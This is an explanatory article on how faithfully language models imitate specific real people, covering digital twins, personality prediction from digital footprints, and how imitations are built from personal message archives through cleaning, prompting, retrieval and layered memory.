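# How faithfully language models imitate specific real people

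## What it means to imitate a particular person

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can imitate a particular person if given records that the person has left behind, such as messages, posts, books, interviews or survey answers. The person is the *target* of the imitation and the records are the target's *traces*. People have built such imitations to answer surveys in someone's place, hold first conversations with strangers on someone's behalf, and let mourners talk with a chatbot that speaks as a dead relative (a *griefbot*).

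Suppose a woman called Nadia hands over ten years of her private messages so that a language model can imitate her. Two studies have used archives of that length: *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used the lead author's own messages, and *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a volunteer's. The messages answer some questions about Nadia, such as where she went on holiday in 2019. But suppose a friend asks the model what she thinks of the council's plan to close the high street to cars, which she has never written about. The model will reply anyway, probably fluently, and it is hard to find out whether Nadia would have given the same reply.

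Imitating Nadia is a different aim from that of an assistant that learns she likes short emails and aisle seats. Wellyanto and colleagues call a tool that fits its user *personalized* and use *personal* only for a system meant to replicate the user.

### Four things an imitation can get right

A model can imitate a person's style but get her opinions wrong, or the reverse. Nadia types in lower case, skips full stops and begins half her messages with "honestly". Asked about closing the high street to cars, a model imitating her writes, "honestly about time, half those cars are just circling for a space". Anyone who texts with her would recognise the style, but when a friend asks the real Nadia, she writes, "honestly no, mum can't walk from the car park and the bus is a joke". A model could also write, "I would oppose the closure, because residents with limited mobility depend on access by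 car." That is roughly Nadia's view, but it doesn't sound like her.

Imitating Nadia can mean reproducing her manner of writing, her opinions and judgments, the facts and memories of her life, or her actions. A good imitation would describe her mother's bad hip correctly and would not invent a brother. A model that predicts her opinions perfectly may still get her actions wrong. For example, Nadia objects to the closure but leaves the consultation form in a drawer, and the model may predict that she will send it back.

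Researchers divide the aspects of imitation in slightly different ways. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for imitations of individuals, separates what a person says from how the person says it. The first category covers consistency of opinion, recall of memories and logical reasoning, and the second covers vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. Wellyanto and colleagues, who studied the clues by which friends recognise one another in text, sort them into style, personality and biographical facts, and include a person's values among the facts. Work on individuals seldom treats choices as a separate category, but *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models reproduce the answers of whole groups, separates questions about attitudes from tasks in which people had to choose, for instance between gambles or between two bad outcomes in a moral dilemma.

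The archive also contains very different amounts of evidence for the four. Ten years of Nadia's messages hold tens of thousands of samples of her punctuation. She mentions her mother's hip perhaps thirty times. She never mentions the high street, and the related evidence is mixed, since she complains about traffic but also drives her mother to the pharmacy every week. The form in the drawer is probably missing too, because people don't usually text anyone about things they fail to do.

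### How a language model can speak as many people

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write a reply, the software repeatedly picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The starting text, called the *prompt*, can include a question, instructions, a description of a person or thousands of that person's messages, and all of it affects the reply.

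The probabilities come from training. In *pre-training*, developers run the model over a very large collection of books, articles, forum threads and computer code, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is a *base model*. It continues documents, so it will complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with five more questions, as if the page were an exam paper.

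The usual explanation of how a program that continues documents comes to imitate people is that text by one author is consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a speaker as a set of traits, values and habits of style that persist from one document to the next. Someone may write formally at work and loosely to friends, but the way that person responds to each setting stays fairly constant. A model that infers these constants from the first few lines can predict the rest more easily, so training for prediction favours models that can tell what sort of person is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has some internal model of Obama. To continue a forum thread, it needs something similar for several strangers at once. The idea is still a hypothesis,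 and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a finished chatbot's behaviour it explains.

Obama is an easy case because the training text contains many of his speeches. It contains little or nothing by a private person like Nadia, so the model has to learn nearly everything specific to that person from the traces.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let *c* be the text so far, *u* the next utterance and *z* the speaker, including the speaker's mood and goals at that moment. Nobody labels the speaker in the training data, so the model's prediction is in effect an average over all the speakers who might be writing. With a finite list of speakers it comes to

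p(*u* | *c*) = Σ p(*z* | *c*) · p(*u* | *c*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the speakers *z*. The first factor is how probable each speaker is, judging by the text so far, and the second is how probable the utterance would be from that speaker. Imagine that only two people could be writing about the high street, a cyclist who would welcome the closure nine times in ten and a daughter with a frail mother who would welcome it two times in ten. If the text so far fits both equally well, the probability of a welcoming reply is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Now add some messages about lifts to the pharmacy, enough to move the weights to 0.1 and 0.9. The probability drops to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Nothing in the model has changed. The longer prompt has made one speaker more probable than the other.

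A short description therefore leaves most of a person unspecified. A prompt with three or four demographic facts fits many people, and Kang and colleagues point out that two runs of the same prompt may produce people who contradict each other on anything those facts don't settle. They don't count this as an error in the model, since the experimenter asked for anyone who fits the description and both people do. A long life story or samples of the target's own conversation reduce the number of people who fit.

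Chatbots go through a further stage, *post-training*, which turns the base model into a helpful assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the weights until helpful, accurate and harmless replies become probable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters, and post-training as teaching it to play this one.

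Anyone who wants a model to imitate Nadia therefore has to choose between a base model and a post-trained one. A post-trained model follows the instruction "answer as this woman would", while a base model treats it as more text to continue. But Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims at one consistent voice, and that the model loses much of its flexibility to take on whatever personality the prompt suggests. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly changes which character the model plays and leaves its concepts for representing characters largely unchanged. Both could be right, since those concepts may remain in the weights but be harder to elicit.

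### Describing a person and measuring a match

A *digital twin* is a language model that has been given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The description of the person in the prompt is called the *persona*, though writers on pre-training use the same word for any character a model can play. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared personas ranging from fourteen demographic facts to a person's complete answers to 500 questions. Builders can also search the person's archive for passages relevant to the current question and add them to the prompt (*retrieval*), or continue training the model on the person's own text (*fine-tuning*).

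Many personas include a personality profile, and the standard one is the *Big Five*, which scores a person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, some psychologists arrived at these traits by studying the words that different languages have for describing character, and others by analysing which answers on personality questionnaires tend to go together. People usually take the test by rating statements about themselves on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the 50-statement version used in *The rising use of cognitive enhancement drugs and predictors of use*, "I am full of ideas" counts towards openness, "I am always prepared" towards conscientiousness, "I start conversations" towards extraversion, "I sympathize with others'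 feelings" towards agreeableness and "I get irritated easily" towards neuroticism. Each trait's score is the sum of ten ratings. These scores describe a person only coarsely, since Nadia could share all five with a neighbour who is eager for the cars to go.

Researchers very often measure how well predictions track real people with a *correlation*, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the predictions rise and fall in perfect step with the real values, at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and at −1 they move in exactly opposite directions. Here are five invented people who rated the street closure from 1 to 5, with a model's prediction for each.

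| Person | Real answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 |
| Ema | 5 | 4 |

Both columns average 3. To find the correlation, we multiply the real answer's difference from 3 by the prediction's difference from 3 for each person. Ben's product is (−1) × (−1) = 1, Dev's is 1 × 2 = 2, Ema's is 2 × 1 = 2, and the other two are zero, so the total is 5. Perfect agreement would give 10, so the correlation is 5/10, or 0.5.

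The square of the correlation, here 0.25, is the *share of variance explained*. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The five real answers average 3, and their squared distances from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. Guessing 3 for all five people would leave a total squared error of 10. Using the best straight line from the model's predictions to the answers would reduce that error to 7.5, a drop of one quarter.

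The share of variance a correlation explains is its square, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 per cent and one of 0.2 explains 4 per cent. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough guidelines, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, though Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025) stress in *Meaningful Associations Redux* that the importance of an effect depends on the question and the context. A correlation also ignores constant error. Adding ten points to every prediction in the table would leave *r* at 0.5, so researchers also report measures of exact agreement.

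### Recognition and prediction

One way to test an imitation is to see whether it fools people. Such tests are modeled on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden participants and has to work out who is who. Wellyanto and colleagues changed the game so that the interrogator knows the target personally, chats with the target and an impersonator at the same time, and then picks the real one. Guo and colleagues gave readers shuffled replies to the same question, one of them genuine, and had them rank the replies by how plausibly each came from the target.

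Tests of this kind measure whether a reader recognizes the person, so the result depends on the reader as much as on the model. A stranger who has seen a short profile of Nadia has almost nothing to check a reply against. A colleague who knows how she types would probably accept "honestly about time" as hers, but her brother would not.

What counts as imitating a particular person also depends on what the test lets readers ask. Wellyanto and colleagues gave their players a topic, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions, so players could make little use of shared memories. Guo and colleagues mixed everyday prompts with questions about the target's lasting preferences. A reader who knows those preferences can reject a reply for its content, even if it copies the target's style well.

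The other way is to ask the target and the twin the same question separately and compare their answers. Peng and colleagues did this, pairing each twin with its human counterpart. This method measures prediction and hardly measures style, because the answer is often just a number on a scale. A twin of Nadia could do very well on it and still be unable to write one message that her friends would take for hers. The "about time" reply might fool half her contacts, but it would count as a miss here.

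*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates holding a conversation from judging it. The researchers took people who had talked to strangers over video and then rated how much they liked them. They had the AI twins of two such people hold the conversation instead, then asked each twin for its own rating. This let them vary the conversation and the rating one at a time. According to the researchers, the usual checks cannot separate these steps because they establish only that a twin sounds human or that it fills in questionnaires as its owner does.

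Testing prediction, unlike testing recognition, requires the target's real answer. Researchers can ask for the person's opinions and observe their choices. If the target is dead, researchers can still hold back some of the person's writing and test the model on that. But if a dead person never answered a question, there is no real answer to compare with the model's, and only people who remember the person can judge the reply.

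## What digital footprints reveal about personality

Researchers can easily get a target's real answers about personality by handing out a questionnaire. In hundreds of studies, they have tested how well a computer can guess people's Big Five scores from their *digital footprints*, the traces people leave when they use websites and phones, such as the pages they like, the posts they write and the calls they make. The results matter for any imitation of Nadia because someone who has her messages but not her opinion of the high street might hope to infer her personality from the messages and then her opinion from her personality.

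### The standard method

Most of the studies follow the same steps, which Marengo and Montag (2020) describe in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*. Volunteers fill in a Big Five questionnaire and let the researchers collect data from their accounts. The researchers turn each account into a row of numbers, such as how many posts the person wrote in a year, whether they like a certain page, or how often they use a certain word. A machine learning program is trained to predict the questionnaire scores from these numbers. The researchers then correlate its predictions with the scores.

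The correlation means little unless the program is tested on people whose scores it hasn't seen. Given thousands of pages and a few hundred volunteers, a program will always find coincidences. If the four most anxious volunteers all like the same bakery, for example, the program may treat liking it as a sign of anxiety. Researchers therefore hold some volunteers back during training and test only on them. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the volunteers into, say, ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested.

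Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with the Likes of 58,466 Facebook users in the United States. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked something and a 0 everywhere else. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition condensed the columns into 100 composite ones, in effect grouping Likes that tend to occur together. Each user now had 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, and the prediction was a weighted sum of them:

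predicted trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The program chose α and the weights β to fit the questionnaire scores. For users not included in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits. The same method's predictions of age correlated with real age at 0.75. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85 per cent of the time. Some of the clues were obscure, such as liking curly fries, which went with a high score on an intelligence test. People who liked Hello Kitty tended to be open to experience and not very conscientious.

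Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the 0.43 for openness from Likes is close to the questionnaire's own *test-retest consistency* of 0.50, the correlation between the scores that the same people get when they take the test twice. But the questionnaire was a weak test, because it had only 20 statements for all five traits and short tests are noisy. Big Five tests usually reach 0.67 to 0.85 when people repeat them after a few weeks, according to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021).

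### Computers against friends and spouses

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a predictor of this kind with people who knew the target. The 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and their Facebook friends also rated their personalities on a questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and friends' ratings at 0.49. Stanford News (2015) reported that only a spouse came close to matching the computer. The computer's judgments also predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than people's judgments did, and they predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores.

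The size of the computer's lead is uncertain. For the same study, Marengo and Montag list correlations between 0.38 and 0.51 depending on the trait, with an average of 0.43. The comparison also covered only five trait scores. A friend may rate Nadia's extraversion slightly less accurately than a computer, but the friend still knows about her mother's hip and could probably guess what she thinks of the high street.

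### What the pooled studies show

*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018), a *meta-analysis* that combines the results of many studies, found correlations between digital footprints and personality traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag combined 23 studies of Facebook alone and found a correlation of 0.34 across all traits, which they judged too weak for assessing individuals but possibly useful for groups. Seventeen of those 23 studies drew on the same pool of volunteers, the users of a Facebook app called myPersonality, so their results are far from independent.

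Smartphone data predict extraversion about as well, but the other traits less well. In *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, Marengo, Elhai and Montag (2023) found correlations of 0.35 for extraversion and 0.23 to 0.25 for the others. Extraversion is probably easier to predict because phones log calls and texts, and the studies that used those logs predicted it better.

Human judges did better than computers in *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), which pooled studies of both. Agreement between people's ratings of others and self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, over 24,124 rated individuals. Computer predictions reached 0.30 across 42 studies. This comparison is looser than the one by Youyou and colleagues (2015), in which humans and the computer judged people from the same sample, but it covers far more research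 and suggests that the computer did unusually well in the 2015 study.

The lowest estimate comes from *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026), which found across 41 studies that digital footprints predict only about 5 per cent of the variance in personality, a correlation of about 0.22.

| Meta-analysis | Traces | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
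| Azucar and colleagues | Social media | 0.29 to 0.40 | 8 to 16% |
| Marengo and Montag | Facebook | 0.34 | 12% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Smartphones | 0.23 to 0.35 | 5 to 12% |
| Hinds and Joinson | Mixed digital data | 0.30 | 9% |
| Perla and colleagues | Mixed digital data | about 0.22 | about 5% |

Perla and colleagues blame weak methods for the higher figures. In their analysis, a study's rigour determined its reported accuracy far more than the type of data or model did. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers and found only 44 that clearly used separate groups of people to train the program, choose among versions of it and run the final test. Without that separation, researchers can try many versions on the test group and report the best, whose score may be partly luck. One paper in the review reported perfect classification for three of the five traits, although people's own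 scores vary when they retake a personality test. Among the myPersonality studies, one with 250 users and no held-out group reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71, while Kosinski and colleagues, with over 54,000 personality scores and cross-validation, got 0.29 to 0.43.

Marengo and Montag checked whether cross-validation lowered the reported accuracy and found no significant effect, but they recorded only whether each study tested on unseen people, so they would have missed subtler errors. Perla and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about the typical study, though carefully run studies with a lot of data per person can be more accurate. Novikov and colleagues estimate that the highest credible accuracy is 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait.

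### Why the predictions fall short

Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, since no predictor can track the random part of a person's score. If a test has a test-retest consistency of 0.75, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate with the test scores at only √0.75, or about 0.87. Correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.34 to 0.34/0.87, or 0.39, so noise explains only a little of the gap.

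People also choose what to post. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises research finding that more active users of social networks come across as more open, conscientious and extraverted online than offline. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* studies this kind of mismatch by comparing users' own personality scores with traits predicted from their Likes and status updates. What a prediction study counts as error may partly be the difference between someone's personality and how they present themselves online.

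Novikov and colleagues report on a program that predicted Flickr users' extraversion from their favourite pictures. Its predictions correlated at roughly 0.70 with the impressions of strangers who had seen the pictures, and at roughly 0.28 with the users' own scores. The program probably agreed more with the strangers because both drew on the same evidence. An imitation that convinces strangers may therefore reproduce the impression a person makes and still misrepresent their personality.

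Predictors also lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In one experiment that Novikov and colleagues describe, researchers trained models on either Facebook posts or transcribed speech, then tested each model on the other kind of text. Accuracy fell from 67 to 60 per cent in one case and from 61 to 53 in the other. Another group trained a model on forum posts scored by strangers and tested it on texts by people who had rated themselves. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average score for everyone. Nadia's private messages differ from public posts at least as much as a forum differs from an essay, so we may learn little about her from a predictor that works on Facebook.

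Even a fairly accurate prediction can lack properties of the trait it predicts. Predicted traits correlate with one another more strongly than measured ones do, so five predicted scores provide fewer than five independent pieces of information about a person. In a group of software developers, two underlying dimensions accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in all five predicted traits. Predicted scores were also less stable than self-reported ones in the one study in the review that retested people after some weeks. Novikov and colleagues warn that two measures can correlate with each other at 0.95 and still differ by up to 0.29 in how strongly they correlate with a third variable, such as job satisfaction. So even if sociable people score high on measured extraversion, they may not score high on extraversion inferred from Likes.

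### Language models as readers of personality

A language model can attempt the same task without training on volunteers' scores if a researcher pastes someone's writing into the prompt and asks the model to rate the writer. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) collects recent results on text by real people, from both fine-tuned and off-the-shelf models. The correlations were 0.37 for answers to interview questions, about 0.40 for life stories, 0.42 for stream-of-thought writing and 0.53 for answers to open-ended questions. The last figure came from a fine-tuned model.

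These results look somewhat better than those for Likes, but the participants wrote the texts at a researcher's request. A question about the turning points of your life prompts you to reveal more of your character than you would in an everyday message, such as one asking whether anyone has fed the cat.

Ordinary posts gave a much poorer result. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) studied 125 myPersonality users who had each written at least 25 Facebook posts, averaging about 870 words per person. They gave a model each user's posts, told it to act as that user's digital twin, and had it rate the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire on a five-point scale. They then averaged the ratings into trait scores and measured how many points these missed the user's real scores by, on average.

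The most useful test was to run the same models without any posts. When the models rated openness one statement at a time, Gemma missed by 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4 missed by 0.50 with the posts. Both did better than scores drawn at random from a large internet sample, which missed by 0.68, but this is weak evidence that the models learned from the posts. Random draws are easy to beat, because with bell-shaped scores, always guessing the average makes errors about 30 per cent smaller.

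The posts helped in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without the posts to 0.68 with them, and GPT-4 improved slightly on openness and agreeableness. In other cases the posts made little difference or increased the error, and longer samples did not steadily reduce it.

The models' errors also varied widely between users. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Models probably start from the flattering assumption that people are open. When Wigler and colleagues gave newer models a personality questionnaire without asking them to play anyone, the models rated their own openness at 4.6 or 4.7 out of 5. The Facebook users also scored high, with a median of 4.25, so a model that assumes everyone is open will look accurate except on the users who aren't.

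A predictor with weak evidence should keep its guesses near the average, so this pull towards the middle is partly sensible, but it makes for poor twins of unusual people. The study's four models were old by late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better. The real scores came from a different Big Five questionnaire from the one the twins filled in, which adds some error that no model could avoid. The results are given as errors rather than correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.34 for Facebook.

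### Recovering a trait that a model was given

Wigler and colleagues reported a far higher correlation, 0.75, for personality scores that one model recovered from another model's stories. They started with 290 people's answers to a 60-item questionnaire covering honesty-humility and five traits similar to the Big Five. Claude Opus 4.6 used all of each person's answers, plus other test scores and biographical facts, to write a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-question interview about their life, producing about 8,000 words. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire as that person would.

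The correlations between the recovered scores and the real ones ranged from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. The average correlation, 0.75, is 85 per cent of the consistency that people show when they retake a longer version of the questionnaire after about two weeks. With the biographical details removed, other models also matched a story to the right description out of five 79 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

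But this process started with the target's personality, in the form of questionnaire answers. The experiment shows that a model can express a trait it has been given clearly enough for another model to read it back. Inferring a trait from what someone happened to write is much harder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all people are outgoing. A model told to write the life story of an outgoing person might include a party nine times in ten, and for a shy person once in ten. A reader who finds a party in the story can then be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent sure that its subject is outgoing. In real messages, an outgoing person might mention a party three weeks in ten and a shy person two weeks in ten, since shy people go to parties too. A reader who finds a party in a week of messages can then be only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60 per cent sure that the writer is outgoing.

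Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing their 0.75 with results from real text for much the same reason, and their own data support the warning. When they tried to recover personality from recordings of 248 of the same people in short conversations, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.42 depending on the trait. They also rated the invented stories and the real conversations for qualities such as warmth, vulnerability and humour. The two sets of ratings matched only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.18, or about 3 per cent of the variance.

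Di Cursi and colleagues also gave their four models the users' true Big Five scores instead of the posts and had them fill in the questionnaire again. GPT-4 reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well, including for people at the extremes, but the three smaller models did not do so reliably.

### From a trait to a choice

Suppose a program has inferred Nadia's agreeableness from her digital traces. How much this helps to predict whether she supports closing the high street depends on two correlations, one between the traces and the trait and one between the trait and the choice. Suppose the first is 0.33, about the average for Facebook data, and the second is 0.30, medium by Cohen's guidelines. Assume too that the traces are related to the choice only through the trait.

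All quantities here are in standard deviations (the square root of the variance). A person whose predicted trait is one standard deviation above average will on average have a real trait 0.33 above it. Each standard deviation of the real trait raises support for the closure by 0.30, so the expected rise in support is 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.099. This product is also the correlation between the prediction and the choice. Its square is just under 0.01, so the traces explain just under 1 per cent of the variance in support. If the town splits evenly over the closure, a program with this correlation would guess about 53 people in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by chance.

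For many choices, even this estimate is too high. Wigler and colleagues note that personality typically correlates with behaviour in economic tasks at only 0.10 to 0.20, which would lower the estimate to between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. Advertisers have tried inferring customers' personalities from their digital footprints and tailoring messages to match. Perla and colleagues found that the combined effect approaches zero after correcting for flaws in the studies.

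The figure is so small because it assumes that the traces work only through the trait, which is often false. Kosinski and colleagues told Democrats from Republicans using Likes, without estimating anyone's personality first. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates at a correlation of up to 0.43, higher than most studies report for any personality trait. Traces can also contain direct evidence about a choice. Nadia's messages mention the lifts to the pharmacy and the unreliable bus, which are better evidence of her choice about the high street than her agreeableness is. A program that reduces ten years of messages to five scores loses those details.

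## How an imitation is built from an archive

To use those details, a builder has to get the messages into the model. Wellyanto and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they did this for the Personal Imitation Game, their version of Turing's test, in which their program imitated their lead author. The lead author's archive held 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations from 2013 to 2024. That was far more than the model could process at once, so they had to choose what to give it for each reply.

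### Export and cleaning

Each messaging service keeps its records in a different place. A free program read the author's iMessages from a database on his Mac, WhatsApp has an export button, and Meta lets people download their Facebook Messenger and Instagram history. Tinder and Hinge supply a copy on request, but it includes only the messages the user sent. Some builders can now skip the export, because in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and read a user's Apple Messages directly. Critics objected that the other people in those conversations had not agreed to it.

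The exported archive was uneven. Messenger supplied 65 per cent of the messages. Tinder supplied over a quarter of the conversations but only about 1 per cent of the messages. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, and the longest had 10,004. The author wrote 39 per cent of the messages, about 169,000, and 2,949 other people wrote the rest.

He then put dates and names into one format and deleted links, pictures, automatic notifications and conversations he judged too sensitive. He replaced people's names with codes and destroyed the list matching codes to names. Wellyanto and colleagues note that removing names can limit what the system recalls. If Nadia's archive went through the same process, her friend Karim might become "person 0412", and the imitation couldn't mention Karim by name even to someone who had been at the wedding. Deleting sensitive conversations may weaken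 the imitation more, since those are often the ones in which people say what they think about money, religion or their families.

### What counts as a conversation

Wellyanto and colleagues treated everything the author and another person had exchanged on one platform as a single conversation, and the longest lasted more than nine years. Training a model requires shorter units, because the model learns from pairs of a message and its reply. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) start a new conversation whenever six hours pass without a message. They also drop repetitive phrases, one-sided exchanges and very long messages.

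Guo and colleagues use much shorter windows. They merge messages that one person sends within two minutes of each other and pair a message with a reply only if the reply comes within five minutes. They also delete replies that carry little information, such as bare acknowledgements. Their volunteer's ten years of messages came to 12,151 conversations of about six messages each.

These rules affect what a model can learn about someone. Suppose Nadia's brother texts at nine to ask what the hospital said, and Nadia replies at lunchtime with a long account of their mother's hip. The six-hour rule keeps the question and answer together, but the five-minute rule separates them, so it favours quick banter over considered replies. And if Nadia answers half of her messages with "k", a filter for empty replies removes a habit her friends would recognise.

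### Describing the person in the prompt

The simplest way to use what is left is to write a persona for the prompt.

Wellyanto and colleagues' persona had three parts. The author spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. He took a 120-question Big Five test, and the team turned each of its 30 detailed scores into a phrase, so that 14 out of 20 for cheerfulness became "a bit cheerful". They also listed his writing habits, including favourite words, sentence structure, typos and emoji.

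The descriptions filled gaps in the messages, because people rarely text their friends the basic facts of their lives. They also explained oddities such as "ok2", Indonesian slang the author uses, which the model treated as a typing error until it had the list of habits. The personality scores seemed to help least, mainly by offsetting the model's default politeness. These are impressions from building the system, since the team never removed one part at a time to measure its effect.

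A self-description also includes only what the target knows and chooses to mention. Nadia might sincerely describe herself as easy-going about local politics but be wrong.

Builders can add samples of the person's conversation. Shi and colleagues gave some of their models a single hand-picked chat of 15 to 38 messages and told them to copy its style and ignore its topic. Ye and colleagues built twins from recorded video calls, using three excerpts of about 400 words each, along with the person's age, sex, education and Big Five scores. They hid names, organisations and places.

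A sample conveys things that are hard to describe, such as how long Nadia's replies are and when she sends three short messages instead of one. But it only shows her messaging one person on one day. Shi and colleagues found that Claude picked up abbreviations and emoji from a sample, while all the models that relied on prompting sounded too enthusiastic.

### Searching the archive

Retrieval lets the model see different parts of the archive at different moments. The software cuts the archive into short passages, or *chunks*, and a separate model turns each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new message arrives, the software embeds the current conversation too and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

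similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

Here the vectors *q* and *c* are the embeddings of the current conversation and of a chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Wellyanto and colleagues cut the archive into chunks of 500 *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a model processes, and retrieved the 50 closest chunks before each of the impersonator's replies. They chose both numbers without testing alternatives. If a message with its date and sender takes about 25 tokens, the archive holds around 11 million tokens, while their model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could process at most 1 million at once. On the same assumption, 50 chunks hold about 1,000 messages, or one in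 430.

The retrieved messages took up about four-fifths of the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Old messages | 25,000 |
| Autobiography | 3,300 |
| Instructions | 1,500 |
| List of writing habits | 600 |
| Personality scores | 400 |
| State of the current game | 130 |
| Total | about 31,000 |

The instructions told the model that it was not a helpful assistant, and forbade bullet points, repeated messages and biographical facts that appeared in neither the autobiography nor the old messages. They didn't mention deception or a rival player. The state of the game included the topic, the time left and the chat so far. The software rebuilt the prompt whenever a new message came in, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents. Nobody can run the system again, because the team destroyed the processed messages when the study closed and Google has retired the model.

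Retrieval works well when the target has already discussed the question, as with a past holiday. The high street question is harder. A search for messages similar to "should the council close the high street to cars?" will find Nadia complaining about traffic. It may miss the more important messages about lifts to the pharmacy, because "outside in 5, bring your prescription" doesn't resemble a question about the council.

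The search also doesn't account for who is asking. Early versions of the impersonator that used only WhatsApp, where the author talked to his family, were polite and reserved. One that used only Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. The final version drew on all six platforms, so a friend's question could get a reply in the tone he used with his relatives. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that future systems take into account the author's relationship with the person asking.

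### Summarising the archive in layers

Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often brought back disjointed or outdated memories, without enough context to make sense of them. Suppose a friend asks an imitation of Nadia how work is going, and the search finds "new job starts monday!!" from 2018, "my boss is driving me mad" from 2021 and "handed my notice in" from 2023. The similarity score gives no preference to the latest message, and none of the three identifies the job. Some facts, such as her mother's walking getting slowly worse over two years, don't appear in any single message.

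They solve this with a three-layer memory that a language model writes in advance. The model first turns the conversations into short memories with dates. Then it combines memories connected by time or cause into longer ones. Finally, it writes general entries that each cover many of these. One such entry, "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)", covers separate memories of tournaments and teammates.

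During a chat, another model manages the memories and always sees the whole top layer. It checks whether the memories from the previous turn are enough for the current one. If not, it picks the relevant top entries and looks at the memories beneath them, and it can also search for similar memories in the same layer. It passes up to seven memories to the model that writes the reply, whose prompt includes an instruction to pay attention to the memories' dates.

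This design could cope better with the high street case, because a manager given an entry such as "looking after mum (2019–2025)" might link it to closing a road to cars, even though the two texts share no words. For comparison, the team also built a simple version that retrieves the seven bottom-layer memories most similar to the last four messages.

But summaries lose information. One memory in the team's sample prompt records that the person enjoys social gatherings, which is true of most people. Even the bottom layer consists of summaries, so the manager can't retrieve the original words, and the summaries don't preserve the person's voice.

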